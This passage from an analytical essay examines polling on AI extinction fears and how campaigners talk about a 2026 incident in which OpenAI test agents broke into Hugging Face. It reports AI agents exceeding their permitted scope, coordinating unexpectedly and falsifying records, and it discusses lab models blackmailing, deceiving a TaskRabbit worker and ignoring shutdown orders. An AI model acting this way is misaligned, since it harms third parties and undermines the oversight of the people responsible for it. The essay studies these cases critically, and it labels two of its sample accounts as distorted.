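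The break-in and the warnings came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, a problem called confounding. If concern about extinction rose between June and September, the break-in or the warnings could have caused the increase, or hearing about the break-in could have made people take the warnings more seriously. A poll in the second half of August that repeated a June question about extinction would have separated the effect of the break-in from that of most of the warnings. The two early June polls could have been the baseline, but pollsters would have had to repeat them before the resignation.

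The break-in may have prompted some of the experts to speak out, in which case part of the warnings' effect on the public is an indirect effect of the incident. Concern should spread this way according to the social amplification framework. But if the experts would have issued the same warnings in September anyway, the incident did not cause them. Polls of the public cannot settle this, because they don't measure why the experts spoke out.

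### A growing gap between liberals and conservatives

In August 2023, a YouGov poll found that 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The parties were also close on general concern about AI in a June 2025 Pew survey. Prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reprints Pew's figures of 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats, along with Pew's remark that Republicans had previously been more concerned. A Clearer Thinking study using data from October 2025 found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

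The later polls mostly show a gap, though its size depends on the question.

| Date | Question | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% (Democrats) | 18% (Republicans) |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% (Democrats) | 37% (Republicans) |
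| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 72% (left) | 61% (right) |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% (Democrats) | 29% (Republicans) |

The August 2025 result from YouGov (2025) seems to show the opposite, but respondents could pick no more than three causes. Fifty-six per cent of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI, whatever they thought of it.

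YouGov's question in early 2026 was about technology in general, but the nine-point gap in the answers suggests that the parties were moving apart several months before the break-in. Part of the increase from 9 points then to 17 points in September may only reflect how YouGov grouped people, because liberals and Democrats are different groups.

In the Public First poll, people on the left and right were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer, at 17 per cent each. But 26 per cent on the left and 17 per cent on the right saw a significant risk, and once the answers are added up the left is 11 points higher. People on the left were also more likely to favour a pause in development, by 58 to 44 per cent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* nonetheless saw little difference between the parties, and Blaze Media stressed how closely they agreed.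 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, in which views did not closely follow party lines.

The largest gap, 24 points, comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is about how serious the risks of AI are. Respondents could have been thinking of risks other than extinction. In an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment, so older partisan disagreements about the environment may explain some of the gap.

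Liberals and conservatives may be split on extinction because they trust different messengers. Engagious (2026), a political message-testing firm, tried the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If warnings by industry leaders raised concern more than the break-in did, we would expect concern to rise mainly among liberals. But the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that conservatives follow Trump's support for rapid AI development and discount anything that might count against it. Votes after the Californian wildfires similarly split along party lines.

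The pattern resembles the outcome Grace feared, in which worrying about AI becomes a sign of belonging to one political side. But concern about AI is still far less partisan than concern about climate change. More than four in ten conservatives are concerned about AI ending humanity, and a majority of people on the right see at least a moderate risk.

Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Strong support for regulation in September is therefore poor evidence that people had come to fear extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a larger share than were concerned about human survival.

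### Which changes the polls can detect

These polls did not measure concreteness, one of the four changes an incident might bring about. Pollsters asked how worried people were and how likely they thought a disaster was, but not how they imagined it happening. If two people told Public First that there was a significant risk, one could have had in mind a detailed story about agents escaping from a laboratory and the other a scene from *Terminator*.

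The polls are almost as uninformative about how familiar people are with the danger. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether people had followed the calls for a slowdown, which is different from knowing about a real case of AI agents escaping a test. Annenberg asked how much people had heard about AI in general. In the spring, 78 per cent had heard at least a moderate amount, and in the summer 76 per cent had.

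There is more evidence on how familiarity with AI products relates to concern, but it is contradictory. In 2023 YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, non-users were the most pessimistic, with 54 per cent expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. The questions differed, and the groups may have changed too. The first people to try chatbots probably included many who already followed the debate about AI, while some of the recent non-users may have avoided AI because they disliked it. Neither result shows how using AI affects a person's views.

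People expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In YouGov's poll of early April, 61 per cent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent expected it to affect their own lives a lot. Similarly, 46 per cent expected negative effects on society, while 28 per cent expected them in their own lives. The Quinnipiac result comes closest to testing whether this changed after the break-in, and it suggests that it did not. That fits the incident, because the victim was a company most people had no dealings with. But a question about harm in daily life would not identify people who enjoy using a chatbot and have started to fear that a later system will kill them.

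The questions about extinction are relevant to spillover, but they can't distinguish it from the effect of the warnings, and some of them don't specify loss of control. People could be concerned about human survival because they expect terrorists to use AI to make a weapon. This is plausible because 52 per cent of people told Quinnipiac they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents. Since 73 per cent were concerned about survival, at least a quarter of Americans must have been both concerned about survival and more worried about human misuse. CBS News also found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but even more people worried about humans using it to do so.

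The poll came soon after an incident in which nobody had ordered the attack, so this preference may mean that the public had not heard that detail or did not think it important. However, Quinnipiac gave no earlier result for the question, so the share choosing autonomous agents could have risen considerably since the spring, even though it is still a minority. Like Seismic's message test, a forced choice also does not measure how worried people are about the danger they rank second.

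None of these results show how long the concern will last. Support for nuclear power began to recover within months of Three Mile Island, and concern about AI extinction seems to have fallen after 2023. YouGov's later *Britons are concerned about AI* is mainly about privacy and trust, and reports that half of Britons still use AI every week. This doesn't show that the fear recorded in September had passed, because people can use a product they think might eventually lead to disaster. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat the September questions in the same words when AI is less prominent in the news.

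### What re-interviewing the same people would add

Two polls with different samples show only the net change in opinion. If 36 out of 100 people have a negative view of AI in August and 39 do in September, three people may have changed their minds, or 20 may have become negative while 17 stopped being so. The first case would suggest that the news affected very few people, and the second that it affected many, in opposite directions. In the second case, researchers studying warning shots would want to know who moved in each direction and why.

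A panel survey, in which the same people are interviewed twice, can distinguish these cases. It also reduces sampling error, because comparing each person's two answers cancels out stable differences between people. Of Annenberg's 1,320 respondents in June and July, 1,241 had also answered in February and March, and Annenberg calculated the changes both ways. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that show the size of the reduction.

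| Opinion | Comparing the two full samples | Following the same 1,241 people |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

For the last question, following the same people narrowed the interval by about a quarter. Getting the same precision from separate samples would take nearly 70 per cent more respondents. If a panel had reduced the standard error in the Reuters/Ipsos polls by the same proportion, from 1.9 points to about 1.5, a rise of 3 points would have been just large enough to be statistically significant.

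Opposition to building data centres in respondents' own areas rose by 12 points in about four months, while expectations of AI's impact on the country stayed roughly the same. Opinion on an AI issue can therefore change quickly without any sign that people think worse of AI as a whole. Residents near the Tianwan nuclear plant also changed their minds most about building in their own area. An AI incident could similarly make people much more worried about one local or practical matter without changing their view of the larger danger.

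Annenberg's survey was well timed for a study of the break-in. It recorded the views of more than 1,300 people just before OpenAI's disclosure, and interviewing them again in August would have measured their reactions before most of the September warnings. But Annenberg had not asked about extinction, so it could have shown a change in general attitudes but not spillover. Pew could also question the same people again, because everyone in its June survey belongs to a standing panel.

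A new round of interviews could ask whether people had heard of the break-in, what they thought had caused it, and how likely they now considered extinction. If estimates rose only among those who knew that nobody had ordered the attack, spillover would be a much more convincing explanation than a general change of mood, but it would not be proven. People who follow AI news closely are more likely to have heard about both the break-in and the experts' warnings. Being interviewed about AI may also make people pay more attention to the next story, which researchers could check by putting the same questions to people who had never taken part.

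## Risks of using incidents to communicate about catastrophe

By September 2026 campaigners could point to a real incident, and the public was already thinking about AI. But an argument built on one event relies on an accurate account of that event, and even people who accept the account can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Some of these failures have already happened, and researchers have studied a similar problem in weather warnings.

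### A story that turned out to be untrue

At a conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. According to PolitiFact, he said the drone was assigned to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. He said training had taught it to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the human when the human refused permission. In the version that spread online, the Air Force then trained the drone not to attack its operators, and it attacked the communication towers they used to stop it.

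The story was easy to picture and illustrated what safety researchers mean when they say a system might resist correction, but it was untrue. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that people shared it widely and some news outlets repeated it before the Air Force denied running any such simulation. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, added a notice to its website. Hamilton now said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

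He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right about the danger, but the story is still poor evidence for it. People can invent such a scenario whether or not AI could ever escape control, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should barely change a listener's estimate of the risk. A real test with the same result would have been much stronger evidence.

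Anyone who had used the drone story to persuade a friend now had to take it back. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* warns that it is nearly impossible to remove an incorrect message from the public record, and that being confidently wrong does more damage than being wrong with caveats. Waiting would have helped here, because experts told the BBC early on that they were very sceptical, and the correction came within about ten days of the talk. Saying "an officer has described" instead of "a drone attacked" would also have helped. The blogger Willison (2023), who had quoted the society's summary on 1 June, later put the correction directly under the quotation, so that anyone who found the story there would also see that it was false.

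### Laboratory tests that look staged

The dispute over blackmail is harder to settle, because the tests did take place. Researchers asked AI models to play an assistant at a fictional company, and some resorted to blackmail when it would help them achieve their assigned goal. Campaigners often cite this as a sign of what AI will do when people get in its way.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares such research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but he recorded every interaction with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

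Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) has some of the same faults. The researchers who designed the blackmail scenario acknowledged that it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario therefore showed that a model could produce blackmail, but gave little evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

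Another well-known example is the claim that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat this seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that most of the alarm over an experiment can come from its cover story. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, nobody worries when it wavers between them. But when a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, people cite this as evidence of existential risk, though the two experiments have the same structure. The results may still not be equally harmless, because a system that sometimes ignores a shutdown order is a practical problem whatever the reason.

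The tests can still reveal dangerous behaviour, even though they do not show how often it will occur, and Carlsmith wanted researchers to provoke bad behaviour deliberately for much the same reason. Summerfield and colleagues say that they take the risk seriously, and they accept that AI systems often exploit badly specified goals. They object to claims that go further than the experiments. A campaigner can meet this objection by saying that researchers set up a scenario to find out whether a model was capable of blackmail, and found that it was.

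The critics were writing a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and the break-in answers only part of their criticism. The victim was a real company, and investigators counted the agents that took part instead of picking out one memorable transcript. But OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards, and some of the test problems had no solution, which also put a kind of pressure on the agents. Nobody has reported how a comparable group of agents behaved when every problem was solvable, so we cannot infer from the incident how often agents in normal use would do the same.

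### How strong the cry-wolf effect is

If campaigners keep raising the alarm and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening. Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* is the standard reference for this idea, and the best evidence outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Forecasters measure the problem with the false alarm ratio:

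false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings)

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, other things being equal. That is a large effect, but casualties are an indirect measure of whether people ignored a warning.

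In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. If the ratio is in percentage points, as the size of the estimate suggests, an increase of 10 points is associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of acting. In a county where 70 per cent of people would otherwise act, that would reduce the share to about 66 per cent. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result and note that most earlier research had found no cry-wolf effect.

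*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) reached a different conclusion from earlier work. Across four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. The study concluded that worries about complacency "may be overblown".

Both studies found that people have little idea how often warnings are wrong. Trainor and colleagues found that about 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, though the true ratio in most areas was above one half. It is unclear how people could react to a rate they don't notice, so some other difference between counties may explain part of the effect. Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms do some harm, but it doesn't suggest that a few of them make people stop listening.

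How forecasters word a warning also matters. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided over many trials whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to the InsuranceNewsNet headline *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for people who issue warnings, writes that a single false alarm usually does not reduce responses to later warnings if the public understands why it happened. Citing Breznitz, Mackie also notes that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish. Grace thought the same embarrassment kept people quiet about AI.

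A warning can be worth heeding even if it is usually wrong. The standard rule is to take a precaution when

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss that the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. If going to the cellar costs 1 unit and being caught upstairs costs 100, it makes sense to go whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1 per cent. People who think AI could cause extinction make a similar argument, but they cannot take p from a record of past cases as forecasters can.

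Tornado warnings expire, usually within the hour, and then everyone can see whether they were right. A statement that AI might one day cause extinction has no deadline, so an uneventful year cannot prove it false, though it should lower people's estimates of the risk slightly. The cry-wolf effect is more of a danger for campaigners who predict that the next incident will kill thousands of people, or that disaster will come by a certain date.

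### Suspicion that alarm is marketing

A company that reports an attack by its own model admits a failure, but it also tells customers and investors how capable the model is. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot, and Anthropic used its report on the espionage campaign to argue for building more models like the one the hackers used. People who dislike these companies can reasonably wonder whether the companies benefit from the alarm.

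*Best practices for risk communication* gives the example of a tobacco-funded organisation that warns about lung cancer. People will doubt its intentions, and may doubt the message too, even though smoking does cause cancer. Warnings about AI extinction have the same weakness whenever the best-known people giving them are selling AI. Engagious found, for example, that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei did not move conservatives.

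A motive for publicising an event is not evidence that the event didn't happen, though. The most useful reply is to cite details that a marketing department would have left out, such as the signals OpenAI missed and the test problems that nobody could solve. Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew whose model was responsible, so OpenAI could not have arranged the first announcement as an advertisement without Hugging Face's help.

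Campaigners should also volunteer the weaknesses in this evidence, such as OpenAI's power to redact the outside investigators' findings. *Best practices for risk communication* advises communicators to raise uncomfortable facts themselves, because opponents will otherwise use the omission against them.

### When the incident teaches the wrong danger

Elmore advises campaigners to teach people a general view of AI risk instead of specific scenarios, because listeners easily mistake a scenario for a prediction. The details that help people picture a danger can also narrow their idea of it. Someone who thinks the whole danger is agents escaping from a test will not recognise a different kind of warning, and may think that better-isolated test machines have solved the problem.

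An incident can also persuade people to develop a technology faster. The essay on "epistemological collapse" mentioned earlier uses Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, as its main example of a successful warning shot. By 1959, the US National Science Foundation's budget had tripled from its pre-Sputnik level, and Congress had put billions into education. But Americans responded this way because they had concluded that they were losing a race. The essay accepts that an AI incident could have the same effect on people who already see AI as a race with China.

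Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise a different objection, that extinction from AI is a remote danger. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, they argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, and each step towards such an economy would give people a "checkpoint" at which to intervene. The researchers expect to know in advance if extinction is becoming a credible risk. They also worry that using such an emotive subject to draw attention to AI safety could backfire.

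Someone who accepts this argument could believe everything in the reports on Hugging Face and be no more worried about extinction, because the break-in did not pass any of the argument's checkpoints, such as a factory running itself. But the argument also depends on people noticing a checkpoint and acting on it. The incident gives some reason to doubt that they would, since the company with the best view of its own agents was slow to see what they were doing. Richards and colleagues recognise that an AI might manipulate people into building things for it. They propose training people to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to resist fraudulent emails, which seems optimistic against a system more capable than any human.

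One commenter on Elmore's essay thought campaigners had misunderstood what accidents are useful for. In aviation, investigators study each crash in detail so that engineers can prevent the next one, and nobody needs the crash to prove that safety matters. On this view, fixing the cause of the break-in is the right response. This approach works well for failures that people survive, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to investigate it.

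Campaigners should say which part of the problem a proposed fix would solve. Stronger isolation would make it harder for agents to reach another company, but it would not address why so many agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. More people in Quinnipiac's September poll worried about human misuse than about autonomous agents, so campaigners can't assume that the public has noticed this difference.

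### Repetition and the problem of the harmless failure

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes an argument that this was a warning shot and that people turned it into a joke. They knew Sydney could not carry out its threats, so they shared them as memes, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. By the time a later model could imitate Sydney, the episode was no longer news.

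The argument is that a warning shot always leaves a case for carrying on, because by definition it does no serious harm. If it had, people would call it a disaster. Engineers who investigate industrial accidents use the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way staff gradually come to accept a fault as normal when nothing goes wrong. Eventually the fault coincides with others and the plant blows up, and in hindsight the same evidence looks obvious.

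This is a plausible account of why companies ignore faults, but one chatbot, Sydney, cannot show that the public's attention always declines. In Gallagher's study of American floods, insurance purchases rose after a second flood much as they had after the first. Unlike Sydney, though, floods do visible damage.

Campaigners could respond by using fewer incidents and explaining what is new about each. The AI Incident Database added almost one incident a day in 2025, too many to present each as a new reason for alarm. The essay on epistemological collapse compares AI progress to racing cars, which are a blur to a spectator beside the track at either 150 or 400 miles an hour. Cotra gave her readers a way to judge the pace of change by comparing the Hugging Face attack with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. A campaigner can do the same by saying how many agents took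 part, whether the victim was real and whether anyone had ordered the attack, and then giving the same details for the previous case.

### When people dispute what happened

The epistemological collapse essay questions whether people could still react to a warning as Americans reacted to Sputnik, because they now follow the separate news feeds mentioned earlier and fear different things. At a PauseAI protest in London in early 2026, concerns ranged from human extinction to the future of human creativity, whereas Americans in 1957 shared a fear of the Soviet Union. The essay suggests that the moment for such a reaction may already have passed, perhaps with the first lawsuits over suicides, while most people saw only a headline.

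The contrast with 1957 is probably overstated. People disagreed about Sputnik's importance then too, and an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The essay also offers no evidence of how many people now disbelieve reports of AI incidents. In the Public First poll, most people on both the left and the right saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they live in entirely separate worlds.

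It is still reasonable to worry about disputed facts, because the public cannot inspect what happened inside a company's computers. The best substitute is agreement among parties with different interests. Hugging Face was the victim, OpenAI had its reputation to protect, and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had their own reasons to look for signs of danger. All three accept that OpenAI's agents broke in but differ on why, so a careful account should state the break-in with more confidence than the motive.

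Full Fact took this kind of care with the drone story. It said it could not verify every simulation the Air Force might have run, and concluded only that no evidence remained once the original source had withdrawn the claim. This might not have satisfied a reader who suspected a cover-up, but it would have shown them what the fact-checkers knew and how they knew it.

### Waiting for a disaster

Elmore has often heard people on her own side say that they "just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this morally wrong, because campaigners are supposed to be preventing disasters, and she thinks it gives them an excuse to put off difficult work. But she understands why the idea appeals to them, since a shocking event might overcome denial, show people that others are worried too, and make AI a higher priority for them, without any awkward conversations.

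Her objection builds on the claim described earlier, that an incident mostly persuades people who are prepared for it. She compares that preparation to a line of dominoes, in which the event only knocks over the first piece. For someone without that preparation, the event is a single domino falling. She calls it a fallacy to credit the last piece of information for a conclusion that depended on all the earlier ones, and she claims that what campaigners gain from an incident will be directly proportional to how much they have done to prepare people.

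The nuclear surveys described earlier only partly support her claim, since some people with no previous objection to nuclear power also changed their minds after Fukushima. "Directly proportional" is therefore too strong. Preparation probably helps people connect an incident to extinction in particular, but has less effect on whether it frightens them.

Waiting for an incident is risky even for someone who disagrees with her about preparation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of an incident that gets the whole country's attention, and that the years are independent. The chance of no such incident in five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, and a group that had only waited would then have wasted those years. If an incident did happen, the group would have no allies or draft laws ready.

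Another commenter proposed hoping for "windows of opportunity" rather than warning shots. These are times when politicians and the public are unusually attentive, for whatever reason. An election, a court case or an expert's resignation could open one without anyone being harmed. This removes most of the moral difficulty, because people can prepare for an event without wanting it, as hospitals do when they rehearse for a train crash.

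The commenter also thought that the two views imply somewhat different strategies. A campaign should spend its money steadily if opinion changes steadily, but if opinion changes in bursts, it should hold some back and have a draft bill and people to explain it ready for the next burst. Elmore agreed with the suggestions and did not think they contradicted her. She replied that no one can use such a moment without having laid the groundwork, which is hard to dispute. The remaining disagreement is about how much to keep in reserve, and nobody has good evidence on that.

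### Three accounts of the same incident

The following accounts of the Hugging Face break-in are invented examples. The first overstates it:

> Hundreds of rogue AIs have escaped from OpenAI, turned on their makers and seized control of a major website. They lied to cover their tracks. This is how human extinction begins, and next time nobody will be able to stop them.

Parts of this are close to the truth. Hundreds of agents did take part, and some falsified parts of their records. But the agents gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, not control of the site. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, which is very different from turning on their makers. The last sentence is also a prediction, and readers will remember it as a false alarm if engineers stop the next group of agents within an hour.

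The second account is dismissive:

> A faulty test at OpenAI caused some software to wander into another company's systems. It was only trying to finish its task. Engineers caught it, nobody was hurt, and better security will stop it happening again.

This account has fewer outright errors, which makes it harder to correct. It is right that the test was faulty and nobody was hurt. But the word "wander" obscures a deliberate series of steps, and the account omits the number of agents, their unplanned cooperation and the delay before OpenAI noticed. It also treats the good outcome as proof that the system worked, as people often do after a near miss, and its promise about security is as much a guess as the prediction of extinction.

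The third says what happened and what follows from it:

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and reached some of its internal data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, communicating in a way OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI noticed three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and then shut the agents down. The incident shows that AI agents can act together against their makers' wishes and do real damage before anyone stops them, but not that these agents wanted power, meant to hurt people, or could have resisted being shut down. Experts disagree about whether more capable systems could resist shutdown.

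The account says by its second sentence that nobody ordered the attack, so a reader who stops there still learns what separates loss of control from misuse. It says "about 700 of the 1,200" because *Best practices for risk communication* reports that most people understand frequencies better than percentages. It avoids words such as "rogue" and "conspired", which Summerfield and colleagues would say attribute more of a human mind to the agents than the evidence supports. It also states what evidence is missing, so a sceptic who points out that OpenAI switched the agents off cannot fairly accuse the writer of hiding anything.

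Its main disadvantage is that it is about three times as long as either of the others, and few people will share it. A shorter version could say that hundreds of AI agents broke into a real company without anyone telling them to, that their makers were slow to notice, and that this is a reason to worry about more capable systems but not proof of a coming catastrophe.

Nobody knows yet whether the careful account would persuade as many people as the overstated one. *Best practices for risk communication* recommends testing any message on its intended audience, and a test here would be simple. Researchers could give each account to a separate group and ask who had ordered the attack, whether something similar could happen again, and how likely human extinction from AI is. A week later they could show everyone the facts that the first two accounts got wrong or left out, and ask again. If the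 overstated account raised estimates the most at first, and those estimates then fell the most, campaigners would know how much persuasive effect they lose when an exaggeration is corrected.
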